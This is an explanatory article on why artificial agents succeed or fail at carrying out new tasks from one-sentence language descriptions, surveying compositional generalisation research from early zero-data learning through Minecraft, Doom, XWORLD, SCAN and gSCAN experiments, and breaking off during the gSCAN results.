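# Zero-shot performance of agents on tasks described in language, and why it fails

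## What does it mean to perform a new task from its description?

Robots, game-playing programs and other artificial agents usually learn a task by practising it or by copying someone who can already do it. Zero-shot performance from language means carrying out a task at the first attempt from a one-sentence description, with no practice and no examples. This ability is useful because nobody can train a household robot on every request its owner might make, and an agent that learns by trial and error is often too slow and too unsafe to learn in the owner's kitchen.

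Engineers might train an agent in a simulated room to find any of ten objects on request, which means walking up to the object and looking at it. They also train it to lift five of the ten, but the vase is not one of those five. Then they place the agent in a room with a vase and one other object, and tell it to "lift the vase". The agent has responded to "lift" and to "vase" many times, but never to both in one sentence, and it has never had a reason to lift a vase. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) ran a larger version of this test in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, and their agent almost always lifted the right object, though other agents have performed less reliably on other tests.

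### The agent and its instruction

The agent's policy chooses its actions. The policy is a function, here a neural network, that takes in what the agent observes and returns a probability for each available action. The agent that Hill and colleagues built had 26 actions, such as stepping forward, looking left and gripping, and it needed around 20 consecutive decisions to carry out a simple "find" instruction.

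Engineers commonly train a policy by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, a program gives a reward when the outcome is right (say, one point once the correct object is half a metre off the floor), and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions leading to reward become more likely. The aim is to raise the expected return, which is the average total reward over an episode (one attempt from start to finish). In imitation learning, people record demonstrations and the network learns to reproduce the recorded action at each moment, so no reward is needed.

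An agent that takes instructions needs a second input. Its policy is instruction-conditioned:

π(a | o, l)

The policy gives the probability of action *a*, given observation *o* and sentence *l*. With a vase and a book on the floor, "lift the vase" and "lift the book" start from the same view but call for different movements, so a policy that used only *o* could not distinguish them. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation for robots and defines a task as a range of starting situations, a sentence, and a success function that takes the whole sequence of states and actions and returns 1 or 0.

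That definition doesn't connect the sentence with the success function. Engineers could pair "lift the vase" with a function that returns 1 for kicking it, and the definition would still be satisfied. The agent has to learn in training which objects or actions each word refers to (the word's grounding), and it was never trained on "lift the vase" as a whole.

### Training tasks and held-out tasks

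The general framework comes from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). It starts with the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward function, and a distribution of starting states. To cover many tasks, the framework adds a context, a variable that stays fixed during an episode and determines which level or task the agent is in. The context can change the starting state, the physics, how things look, or what earns reward. In the room, it determines which two objects are present and which one the agent should lift. The sentence makes only the second of these visible to the agent.

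Researchers then choose one set of contexts for training and another for testing. The problem, which Kirk and colleagues call zero-shot policy transfer, is to train only on the first set and produce a policy that earns the highest expected return on the second. Researchers cannot use data from the test contexts to produce the policy or train it further. The agent may use its memory within an episode, but it cannot carry what it learns into the next one.

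The generalisation gap compares the two sets:

gap(π) = R(π, training contexts) − R(π, test contexts)

Here R is the expected return, averaged over the contexts in the set. An agent that lifts the right object in 95% of training trials and 60% of held-out trials has a gap of 35 percentage points. An agent can have a small gap and still perform poorly. For example, one that ignores the sentence and grabs one of the two objects at random scores 50% on both sets, so its gap is zero. Held-out tasks may also be easier than the training tasks, which shrinks the gap even if the agent generalizes no better. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking at held-out performance first and using the gap as a supplement. However, even a high held-out score doesn't show that the agent used the sentence.

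Of the 55 test environments in their catalogue, 20 vary the reward from task to task, but none varies only the reward. When the scene changes along with the goal, an agent may be able to work out the goal from the scene instead of the description.

### What can be new about a new task

The term "new task" covers problems that have little in common. The table lists six, all for the agent that learned to find ten objects and lift five.

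| What is new | Example | What the agent would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The wording (a paraphrase) | "Pick up the candle", after training on "lift the candle" | That both sentences ask for the same action |
| A word | "Lift the ladle", when no training sentence contained "ladle" | What a ladle looks like, from some source other than the room |
| The combination of known words | "Lift the vase" | What "lift" requires with any noun, beyond the five it came with |
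| The length | "Lift the book, then lift the candle, then find the vase", after single instructions only | When a step is over, and which step comes next |
| The direction (a reversal) | "Keep away from the vase", after training on "find the vase" | That an action which used to earn reward is now a mistake |
| The environment | "Lift the candle" in a different game | How candles look and how lifting works there |

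The rows overlap, since a paraphrase often introduces an unknown word. Gao and colleagues sort such cases more formally, by whether the image, the sentence or the correct behaviour has changed. A paraphrase changes only the sentence. Replacing "pick carrot" with "pick knife" when both are on the table changes the sentence and the behaviour. A new kind of object usually changes all three.

Under that scheme, a paraphrase should be the mildest test, because the right movements are exactly those of training. Yet in the robot benchmark *Colosseum V2* (2026), rewording the instruction lowered the success rate of π0.5, a vision-language-action model, by about 19% on average in single-arm tasks. The drop was 0.3% for ACT, a policy trained by imitation, probably because ACT ignores the instruction altogether rather than because it is robust to rewording.

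Unknown words are a separate problem, because skill at combining words doesn't help an agent that doesn't know what one of them means. Google DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA 1 learned its language from scratch, from annotated recordings of play, so it could follow only instructions that used the vocabulary of those annotations. Its successor, described in *SIMA 2* (2025), runs on the pretrained model Gemini. Because Gemini supplies the meanings of words and symbols, the agent can follow instructions in French or Mandarin, although it learned to act from English instructions only, and it chops down a tree when given an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji.

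Kirk and colleagues rank these difficulties in more general terms. Suppose training varies friction while gravity stays fixed, and varies gravity while friction stays fixed. A test that changes both at once, within the ranges already seen, is combinatorial interpolation. "Lift the vase" is the same kind of test, with a verb and a noun in place of friction and gravity. A test outside the trained range is extrapolation, which is harder, and hardest when the values have no natural order and so no trend to continue. Unlike a five-step sequence, which extends a scale that begins with one and two steps, an unseen word such as "ladle" has no place on a scale. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard reinforcement learning policy to handle an entirely unseen value correctly without prior knowledge.

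Reversal doesn't fit this ranking well, because the agent's training pushes it towards the wrong action even when the room, the vase and perhaps every word are familiar.

### Why knowing the words is not enough

The vase case requires compositional generalisation, which is correct behaviour on new combinations of words or skills that the agent met separately in training. People do this so easily that it hardly seems to need explaining. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised it as a problem for neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They observed that people who understand a sentence like "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John", and they named this property systematicity.

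People who can say "John loves Mary" can also say "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn explain that if a sentence consists of a name, a verb and another name, anyone who can assemble the first sentence already has the parts and the rule for the second. A traveller who memorises a phrase book lacks this ability, because each phrase is a separate item. He can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. The explanation also requires words to contribute the same meaning in both sentences. They don't in idioms, so knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help with "kicked the bucket". The same reasoning applies to thoughts, so thoughts must have parts too.

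Nothing in the design of a neural network requires one that can represent "John loves Mary" to also represent "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a network's internal states amount to a list, and that any list is possible, including one with the first sentence but not the second. They grant that someone could build a network that handles both, but they argue that a theory of the mind must also name the mechanism that guarantees it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the point with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table can store all four and never make an error, but nothing in the table explains why it should have four entries rather than three.

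The agent in the room could learn either of two policies. One lifts whatever the noun names. The other lifts only the five objects it was trained to lift, and responds to "lift the vase" by walking up to the vase and looking at it, as it has always done with vases. Both earn full reward on every training trial, so the reward doesn't favour either. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases, the factors that lead a learner to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

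Researchers disagree about how much this still affects modern networks. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, accept that new network designs alone did not solve the problem, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalise systematically. They find much more compositionality in large language models, and judge the gap with humans to be "smaller than ever before", partly because people are not perfectly systematic either. Part of their evidence is a 2023 network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained on many small artificial languages to make it good at interpreting new ones. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that network and found that it struggled with rules even slightly outside its training range and behaved unsystematically on many problems within it.

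To some extent the two camps are answering different questions. One is whether a network behaves systematically, which experiments can test, and the results have improved a great deal. The other, Fodor and Pylyshyn's question, is whether anything guarantees that it will, and the answer to that has barely changed. Someone about to give a robot an unfamiliar instruction cares mostly about how it will behave. But without a guarantee, success with forty nouns is only evidence that the robot will succeed with the forty-first, and that evidence can be misleading.

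### No examples, or a few

The meaning of "zero-shot" has changed. In image recognition, it originally meant recognising classes of object that were absent from training. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025) dates the change to 2021, when OpenAI's CLIP models raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, from 11.5% to 76.2%. After that, the goal became to perform whole tasks that the model had not trained on.

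Few-shot learning allows a handful of examples, which can be given through further training or, with a language model, in the text of the prompt. An agent given even three demonstrations of lifting a vase can copy them without using the sentence that describes the task.

The same model can fail a task zero-shot and do well few-shot. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained language models no larger than GPT-2 on 10,000 sums using the digits one to nine, then tested them on sums that included zero, such as 2+6+0. The models had seen the symbol 0 at the end of answers such as 10, but they still failed. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and models with earlier training on English text needed only about half as many examples. Leaving out a different digit caused no comparable trouble. A single score that combined zero-shot and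 few-shot results would hide the zero-shot failure.

### When has a model "never seen" a task?

If an agent was trained from scratch in a simulated room, checking the list of training instructions shows exactly whether a task is new. This is much harder to establish for a pretrained model, because its training text may well describe the task. Zeng and colleagues met this problem even with a subject as narrow as the number zero. Ordinary web text is full of arithmetic, so they filtered a public collection of it, turning most numerals into words and discarding any document that still contained mathematical symbols, which left only 45.1% of the documents. Filtering the training text this way is feasible for a model of GPT-2's size, but it is hardly an option for anyone who builds an agent on a finished commercial model.

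*SIMA 2* is a typical case. It tests its agent in two environments that were kept out of the agent's reinforcement learning, the game ASKA and the Minecraft-based MineDojo. These tests are zero-shot in the sense that the agent had no practice in either environment. But the agent also has Gemini's general knowledge of the world, and people have written an enormous amount about Minecraft, so Gemini's training text very probably included some of what the agent needed to know in MineDojo.

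Robotics researchers have begun to define novelty relative to a particular body of data. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) counts a test task as demanding new behaviour only if no demonstration in the robot's training set matches the behaviour it requires. A claim of novelty can then be checked against the demonstrations. The definition does not cover what the model could have learned from its pretraining text. Web pages can convey what a vase is, that it breaks, and that people lift it with both hands, but they do not contain the sequence of motor commands that a particular gripper needs to grasp a particular vase.

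## How did the idea begin, and what could the first instruction-following agents do?

Researchers studied learning from descriptions in programs that classify characters and rank drugs before they tried it with agents. In *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008) introduced zero-data learning, in which a model must handle a class or task using only a description, with no training data. They also suggested that someone could eventually give an agent the specification of a problem before it tried to solve it, with few or no examples.

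### Two ways to use a description

Each task *z* comes with a description *d(z)*, which in this work was a list of numbers fixed in advance. The training data contain inputs *x* and the correct outputs for some of the tasks. At test time the model receives an input and the description of a task that was not among them. In slides from the year before, Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2007), in *Generalization to a zero-data task*, set out two ways to build such a model. One treats the description as an extra input. The engineer joins *d(z)* to *x* and trains any ordinary learning algorithm on the longer list:

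output = f([x, d(z)])

The other uses the description to generate the model, so that each description produces its own function of *x*:

output = g_d(z)(x)

Mathematically, the extra-input version is a special case of the generated one. But the choice between them matters a lot when the model is simple, as a small linear example shows.

Suppose an agent has to walk to one of several torches. It knows each torch's colour, from −1 (blue) to 1 (red), and height, from −1 (short) to 1 (tall). It scores each torch by a weighted sum of these two numbers and walks to the torch with the highest score. The description has four entries, for "red", "blue", "tall" and "short", each 1 if the instruction contains that word and 0 if it doesn't.

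If the description is an extra input to a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of colour, height and the description's four entries. Those entries are the same for every torch in the room, so they raise or lower every score by the same amount. However the model is trained, the same torch scores highest for every instruction.

If the description generates the model, each word contributes its own pair of weights, and the weights for an instruction are the sum of the contributions from its words. Training on three instructions might produce the first three rows of this table:

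| Instruction | Weight on colour | Weight on height |
|---|---|---|
| Tall red | 1 | 1 |
| Short red | 1 | −1 |
| Tall blue | −1 | 1 |
| Short blue (never trained) | −1 | −1 |

Because the contributions add up, the last row can be calculated from the others. The weights for "short blue" must equal those for "short red" plus those for "tall blue" minus those for "tall red", which gives (−1, −1). With these weights, a short blue torch scores 2, a tall blue or short red torch scores 0, and a tall red torch scores −2, so the agent walks to the correct torch on its first attempt. It succeeds because the design makes each word contribute independently, and it would fail if "short" meant something different for blue torches than for red ones.

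The generated model that Larochelle and colleagues tested most had this form, plus a term that depends only on the description. For the extra-input route, they used nonlinear support vector machines, a standard type of classifier that can combine the description and input in more complicated ways than adding them.

In their character-recognition test, they set aside six classes of character at random, trained on between 4 and 38 other classes, and measured how often the models confused the unseen ones. They also tried a harder version in which the model could wrongly answer with a class from training. They concluded that models could generalise to classes for which they had no data.

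The drug-discovery results in the 2007 slides were uneven. The task was to rank molecules by whether they were active against a protein. For each of seven proteins, the models trained on the other six and ranked molecules for the held-out protein from its description. A random ranking scores 1 on average on the measure used, and the models usually scored above 2.1 on proteins from training. With one of the two feature sets, the generated linear model scored between 0.85 and 1.61 on the held-out proteins and beat random ranking on five of the seven. The support vector machines did worse than random on five of the seven, but reached about 2.8 on one protein, far above the linear model's 1.39. The descriptions clearly provided some useful information, but they were a poor substitute for training data on the protein itself.

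### Predicting a policy from measurements

A policy is harder to predict than a label because it has to choose well repeatedly as the situation changes. In *Using Task Descriptions in Lifelong Machine Learning for Improved Performance*, Isele, Rostami and Eaton (2017) tried to predict policies for control problems such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. They reasoned that someone who has balanced many poles should be able to guess how to handle a new one from its mass and length, before touching it.

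Their method uses two dictionaries, which are collections of reusable building blocks. The blocks in dictionary *L* are pieces of policies, and the blocks in dictionary *D* are pieces of descriptions. Every task has a recipe *s*, a list of how much of each block to use, and the same recipe has to rebuild both the policy's parameters θ and the description φ:

θ = L s  and  φ = D s

The algorithm learns the dictionaries from tasks on which it has both a description and experience. For a new task it has only the description, so it works in two steps. It looks for the recipe that best rebuilds the description from the blocks in *D*, with a penalty that keeps most of the amounts at zero:

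s = the value that minimises ‖φ − D s‖² + μ‖s‖₁

It then applies that recipe to *L* to get a policy. If a new cart's description is half of one block and half of another, its policy is half of each of the matching policy blocks.

Isele and colleagues trained on 40 versions each of a spring with a weight, a cart with a pole, and a bicycle, and then predicted policies for 40 new versions of each. The predicted policies initially performed better than policies that standard reinforcement learning had begun to train on the new systems. For a simulated quadrotor drone, the predicted controller was as accurate as one trained on that drone. The same approach worked for predicting the position of a robot arm's tip from its joint angles. On 200 unfamiliar arms, models predicted from each arm's dimensions alone had an average squared error of 0.159, compared with 0.70 for models trained on ten measurements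 from the arm.

These descriptions were unusually informative. A mass, a spring constant and a damping constant fully determine how a weight on a spring will move, and performance fell when Isele and colleagues removed some of them. Their analysis also suggests that a description should contain at least as many numbers as the policy has parameters to identify the recipe equally well. This is feasible for a controller with a handful of parameters, but not for a neural network with millions of parameters and a four-word instruction. Isele and colleagues left natural language to future work, which they expected to need more than their linear method.

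### Verbs, objects and analogies

In *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Oh, Singh and colleagues used neural networks throughout and moved closer to language. They built a 3D world from the game Minecraft and filled it with pigs, sheep, cats and other objects. One network learned skills such as picking up a pig, and a separate controller learned to read a list of instructions and call on those skills.

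The skill network receives the current image and two codes, one for a verb and one for an object, such as [pick up, pig]. It returns a probability for each action and an estimate of whether the task is finished. There were three verbs: "visit" meant moving onto the object, "pick up" removed it, and "transform" turned it into ice. Oh and colleagues trained the network on 12 of the 18 pairs of a verb and an object:

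| | Visit | Pick up | Transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | trained | held out | trained |
| Horse | trained | held out | trained |
| Pig | trained | trained | held out |
| Box | trained | trained | held out |
| Cat | held out | trained | trained |
| Greenbot | held out | trained | trained |

Ordinary training did not produce a systematic agent. It succeeded in 99.8% of episodes on the trained pairs and 34.8% on the held-out ones, a generalisation gap of 65 percentage points, although it had practised every verb and every object. (To count as a success, the network also had to judge correctly throughout the episode whether it had finished.)

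To close the gap, Oh and colleagues added an objective based on analogies. Inside the network, the two codes become a task representation, a vector φ that determines which task the network performs. The objective pushes these vectors towards a regular arrangement:

φ(visit, A) − φ(visit, B) ≈ φ(pick up, A) − φ(pick up, B)

In words, "visit A" is to "visit B" as "pick up A" is to "pick up B". Changing the object should change the vector in the same way whichever verb comes with it. If this holds, the vector for "pick up sheep", which the agent never practised, equals the vector for "pick up pig" plus that for "visit sheep" minus that for "visit pig", all of which it did practise. The linear design guaranteed this pattern in the torch example, but here the network has to learn it.

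A network could satisfy the equation trivially by giving every task the same vector. Two further terms in the objective prevent this. One penalises the network when the vectors of different tasks are too close together, and the other when two pairs that are not analogous differ in nearly the same way. The objective depends only on the vectors, so it needs no episodes and can include tasks that the agent has never tried. With it, success on the held-out pairs rose from 34.8% to 99.5%.

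Oh and colleagues tried the analogy objective on two harder problems. In one, they added the verb "interact with", which meant picking up some objects and transforming others. The agent practised this verb on four objects and first had to apply it to a cat and a greenbot in the test. Success was 2.2% without analogies and 99.7% with them. In the other, the agent had to repeat a task a given number of times. It trained on one, three and five repetitions and was tested on two, four, six and seven. Analogies based on simple arithmetic raised success from 24.9% to 94.5%.

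The "interact with" result shows most clearly where the improvement came from. The agent could not have learned from experience that cats are for picking up and greenbots for transforming. The researchers supplied this information by choosing analogies that paired cats with sheep and greenbots with horses. So the experiments establish that a network with well-organised task representations can act correctly on new combinations, but not that a network will organise its representations that way unaided. The 34.8% suggests that this one mostly did not.

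### Following a list of instructions

The controller is the part that handles sentences, such as "Pick up 2 pig". It receives the whole list at once and gets its main reward only when it has completed every instruction in the right order, so it has to keep track of its own progress. It works as follows:

1. It stores each sentence as a vector and keeps a pointer to the one it is carrying out.
2. At every moment it decides whether to change anything. If not, the current skill simply continues.
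3. If it does decide to change, it can move the pointer back one instruction, leave it in place or move it forward one. It then reads the sentence at the pointer and selects a verb and an object for the skill network.
4. The skill network acts, and signals when it believes the task is finished.

The decision in step 2 mattered because boxes appeared at random during the episode, and transforming one earned a bonus. When the trained controller saw a box while collecting pigs, it stopped to transform the box, then went back to the pigs without moving its pointer.

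Oh and colleagues trained the controller on lists of four instructions and tested it on lists of 20. It completed 95% of the training lists, 75% of the long lists made from familiar instructions, and 56% of the long lists with unseen instructions. An episode counted as a failure if even one instruction went wrong. If mistakes are independent, a controller that completes 56% of 20-instruction lists gets each instruction right about 97% of the time.

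Simpler designs did much worse. A network that chose movements directly, without separate skills, completed only 1% of even the short training lists. A controller that could change task only when a skill had finished completed 31% of the short training lists and none of the long ones. It had learned to look for a box after every task, even when there was none, and it ran out of time. A controller that reconsidered its task at every time step finished 18% of the long lists with unseen instructions, and often moved on before it had collected the second or third pig. Following longer instructions therefore depended on knowing when a task was finished, a skill that has little to do with the meaning of words.

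### Learning words from pixels and rewards

The skill network in Oh's study received the verb and the object as separate codes, so the words were already sorted by role. Other groups gave their agents images and plain strings of words, and the agents had to learn that "red" refers to colour and "ladder" to shape.

In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) trained an agent to find and select objects in 3D rooms, following instructions such as "pick the pink striped ladder". When trained on rewards alone, with a vocabulary of 59 words and only two objects in a room, the agent showed no learning after millions of episodes. It began to learn when the researchers also trained it to make predictions, including what it would see after its next action and which instruction words fitted its current view. Such predictions give the network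 something to learn from at every step, while a reward arrives only when the agent selects an object. The agent also learned new words faster when it already knew more. An agent that knew 20 names of shapes learned another 20 faster than one that knew two, which was faster than one starting from nothing.

To test new combinations, Hermann and colleagues held out about 10% of the colour and shape pairs, such as "purple mug", from training. The wrong object in the room also matched a held-out phrase, so the agent couldn't succeed by ruling out an object it recognised from training. The agent learned to pick the right object, even when it had trained only on two-word phrases and had never encountered "purple" or "mug" alone, so it must have learned what each word contributed.

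The agent generalised comparative words for size better than those for shade. It learned "larger" and "smaller" on ten shapes and applied them almost perfectly to five others. It learned "lighter" and "darker" on seven colours and applied them to four others with some mistakes, though better than chance. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the relation between shades is hard to infer from a few colours, given how computers encode colour. All these results are averages over the best five of 16 training configurations, so they show what the design could achieve rather than how reliably it did so.

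More complicated instructions required a curriculum, a series of lessons of increasing difficulty. Hermann and colleagues' agent needed four lessons, each with more objects, words and rooms than the last, before it could fetch an object from a room identified by the colour of its floor. Only an agent that had mastered one lesson could learn the next.

Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017) returned to the choice between adding a description as an extra input and letting it shape the computation in *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*. Their agent moved around a 3D world built from the shooting game Doom, given instructions like "Go to the short green torch". They noted that Oh's analogy objective had built in some knowledge of language, and designed their own agent to start without any. They used 55 of the 70 instructions for training, and the other 15 contained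 new combinations of attributes and objects. In each episode, the agent had 30 steps to reach the correct object among five.

In the simpler version of the agent, the network joins the numbers that represent the sentence to those that represent the image, which is the extra-input route. Chaplot and colleagues proposed a version called gated attention, which turns the sentence into 64 values between 0 and 1. The network also extracts 64 feature maps from the image, each marking where some visual property occurs, and multiplies each map by one of the values. An instruction containing "green" can thus preserve the map for greenness and weaken others. The network learned this by itself. For instance, one of the 64 values was high when the instruction mentioned armour, and another when it mentioned a pillar.

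These are the results with reinforcement learning, as the percentage of 100 episodes in which the agent reached the right object:

| World | Gated, trained instructions | Gated, new instructions | Joined, trained instructions | Joined, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: objects in a row ahead | 100 | 81 | 100 | 80 |
| Medium: objects scattered but in view | 89 | 75 | 80 | 54 |
| Hard: objects anywhere, often out of view | 83 | 73 | 24 | 12 |

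The gap was widest in the hard world, where the gated agent scored 73% on new instructions and the agent with joined inputs scored 12%. This is weak evidence about new combinations, because the joined agent scored only 24% on the instructions it had practised, so its main problem was that it had not learned the task. In the easy world both agents mastered the training instructions and scored about 80% on new ones. The medium world gives the best evidence that gating helps with new combinations, because there the joined agent learned reasonably well but lost 26 points on new instructions, against 14 for the gated one. Overall, gating seems to have made the instructions much easier to learn and, once they were learned, new combinations somewhat easier to handle.

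### A word learned in one place and used in another

Haonan Yu, Haichao Zhang and Wei Xu, at the Chinese company Baidu, worked with a simpler world and a larger vocabulary. In *A Deep Compositional Framework for Human-like Language Acquisition in Virtual Environment* (2017), they presented XWORLD, a maze laid out as a flat grid of walls and objects that an agent sees from above. In *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World* (2018), they used it to test whether an agent could obey a command containing a word that had never appeared in any earlier command.

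The agent trained on two tasks so that it could learn a word in one and use it in the other. It followed commands to go somewhere, and it gave one-word answers to questions about what it saw. Some words, such as "watermelon", appeared in training as answers but not in commands or questions. The agent could learn what a watermelon looks like by answering questions, and later be told to walk to one.

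This works only if knowledge carries over from answering to walking, so Yu and colleagues designed the network to use each word as a detector in both tasks. The network compares the word's vector with the visual features at every place on the map and scores how well the word fits there. To follow a command, it combines the detector maps of the important words into a single map of where to go. To answer a question, it scores the words at the place in question and picks the one that fits best. Whatever improves the watermelon detector in one task also improves it in the other. The part of the network that controls movement receives the combined map and the image but never the sentence, so any two commands that pick out the same place in the same scene lead to the same behaviour.

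The vocabulary had 185 words, enough for over half a million commands. When nothing was held out, the agent reached the right place 90.5% of the time. When the researchers held out half of the word pairs, it succeeded on 84.3% of commands that contained a new pair. When they held out half of the object names, it succeeded on 85.2% of commands that contained a new name. With 90% of the names held out, it succeeded about 60% of the time. Two other networks that could also focus on parts of the image did well on familiar commands, but their success rates fell by as much as 80% when only one object name in eight was held out. It seems that most networks that could combine known words could not transfer a word from one use to another unless their design included a way to do so.

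One of those weaker networks did misleadingly well on commands to go to the spot between two named objects. Its score hardly fell as more names were held out. Yu and colleagues found that it had learned to look for the visual pattern of two objects with a space between them and go to that space, without recognising the objects. This is an early example of a scene shortcut, in which an agent infers its task from what is visible and not from the instruction.

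### From templates to people's own sentences

The instructions in all these worlds followed fixed patterns, such as "pick the X" or "go to the X". A program can produce unlimited sentences like these, all clear and correctly spelled. Instructions from people are scarcer, and people word the same request in many ways.

Chen, Gupta and Marino (2020), in *Ask Your Humans*, built a game in which the player gathers materials and tools on a five-by-five grid to make things. They hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to play it and write instructions. A worker saw a goal, such as a stone pickaxe, typed an instruction for the next step, carried it out, and then typed another. Anyone who wrote keystrokes such as "press left" had to redo the level, because the researchers wanted descriptions of steps. They collected 5,601 games with 35,901 instructions, covering 14 items. Correcting spelling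 and removing rare words left a vocabulary of 212 words. Workers described the same step in different ways. For example, one wrote "Mine the tree" and another "Chop down the tree to get its wood".

Chen's agent writes its own instructions, whereas agents that read game manuals, or follow commands as Hermann's did, receive text when they are tested. Chen's agent is given only the name of the item it has to make. One part of its network writes an instruction for the next step, such as fetching a key, and another part uses that instruction to choose actions. The whole network first learns to imitate the workers' sentences and actions. It then practises by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a finished item. During this stage, the part that writes stays fixed so that its sentences remain intelligible.

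Chen and colleagues tested the agent on 35 items that combined familiar parts in new ways. It had no demonstrations of these items and had received no rewards for them. For example, an agent that had made cobblestone stairs and iron ingots might have to make a cobblestone ingot. The agent succeeded in 69% of games on average, compared with 55% for an agent with the same training but no language. On items that took two steps, the averages were 98% and 81%. On longer recipes, the scores of the agent with language ranged from 98% to zero, depending on the item.

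Extra computation doesn't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues also built agents in which they replaced the network that writes with one trained to reconstruct the current state of the game or to predict the next one. These matched the agent with language on familiar items but averaged only 30% and 22% on new ones. The evidence that language itself made the difference is weaker, because the workers' sentences also contained information about how to divide a recipe into steps, which none of the other agents had in any form. Testing an agent that received the same steps as arbitrary codes would have separated the two explanations.

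### Small vocabularies and simulated worlds

The vocabulary these agents could learn was tiny. Hermann's agent learned its first words from a set of 59, Yu's had 185 words, and even in Chen's study, the researchers kept only 212 of the words that human players used.

All of the instruction followers also operated in simulations, where a program could set up a new room instantly and check automatically whether the agent had succeeded. They needed simulations because they learned slowly. Hermann's agent took thousands of episodes to show any sign of having learned a word.

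They were slow partly because they learned language from scratch. At the start of training, "watermelon", "east" and "the" were equally meaningless to Yu's agent. Chen's agent was a partial exception because it represented the names of items with GloVe, a set of word vectors that other researchers had computed from large amounts of text. This gave it some information about how "iron" relates to "stone" before it played its first game.

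## When do agents combine familiar words correctly in new instructions?

Early results on new combinations varied widely. Without extra help, the network that Oh and colleagues trained succeeded on 35% of held-out verb-object pairs, while Yu's agent followed 84% of commands that contained a new pair of words. The two differed in design, training and environment, so it's unclear which of these mattered. To find out, some later researchers wrote large sets of commands and withheld particular combinations from training, while Hill and colleagues kept one agent design and varied the environment in which it learned.

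### Commands without a world

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, reduced the problem to language alone. In their dataset, SCAN, a network has to translate simple commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice and walk right" becomes jump, jump, turn right, walk. There is no room or objects, so each command always has the same correct translation. The difficulty comes from small words such as "twice", which repeats whatever it follows, "opposite left", which puts two left turns before the action, and "after", which reverses the order of the two halves of the command.

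SCAN's best-known test concerns the verb "jump". In training, "jump" appears only as a one-word command, while "walk", "run" and "look" appear in all kinds of commands. The network then has to translate commands like "jump twice". Lake and Baroni pointed out that a person who learns an invented verb such as "dax" immediately understands "dax twice". Their recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running memory of it, did well on test commands that differed only slightly from the training ones but mostly failed with "jump".

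Some later systems score almost perfectly on SCAN because their designers give them part of the answer. The system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reaches 99.6% after training on randomly generated artificial grammars, but it also receives a specification of SCAN's grammar at test time. The "jump" test was meant to test whether a network could infer that grammar from examples. In the same experiments, Transformers (the network design behind today's large language models) trained only on SCAN's own commands still failed on longer commands and new templates.

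### Adding a world

Many words can't be tested this way, because their meaning depends on the surroundings. The same bottle could be the small one on one table and the large one on another. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced gSCAN ("grounded SCAN"), in which every command comes with a grid of objects.

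The usual grid has six rows and six columns. It contains circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes, and an agent that can walk, push, pull, turn left, turn right or stay put. A typical command is "walk to a red circle hesitantly". The network receives the command and a coded list of what each cell contains, so it doesn't have to interpret an image. It outputs the whole sequence of actions before the agent moves. An answer counts only if every action is correct.

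Two features of gSCAN make the action sequences hard to produce. Objects of the two larger sizes are heavy, so the agent has to push or pull them twice to move them one cell, although no command mentions weight. Adverbs change the whole route. To walk "while spinning", the agent makes four left turns before each step, and to walk "cautiously", it looks both ways first.

Ruis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on more than 300,000 demonstrations. A year later, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, trained a Transformer on the same demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of fully correct sequences for both:

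| What was new in the test | Ruis and colleagues' recurrent network | Qiu and colleagues' Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the arrangement of the grid | 98 | 100 |
| Calling a yellow square "yellow" (in training it was just "the square", "the small square" or "the big square") | 55 | 100 |
| A red square as the target (in training it appeared only in the background) | 24 | 99 |
| Calling a circle of the second-smallest size "small" | 35 | 99 |
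| Pushing a square of the second-largest size (in training the agent only pulled it) | 93 | 100 |
| A target to the south-west | 0 | 0 |
| "Cautiously", after a single example | 0 | 0 |
| "While spinning" together with "pull" | 23 | 22 |
| Sequences of more than 15 actions, on a larger grid | 2 | not tested |

The recurrent network passed only one of the tests that required a new combination, which was pushing a heavy square. Some of its other scores are less impressive than they look. Its 55% on yellow squares is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. It scored 53% on small circles when the command also named the colour, but every such grid held two circles of that colour, so an agent that understood "red" and "circle" but not "small" would be right half the time by picking either. When a command asked for "the red square", the network succeeded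 8% of the time, whereas walking correctly to a randomly chosen object would have scored 17%.

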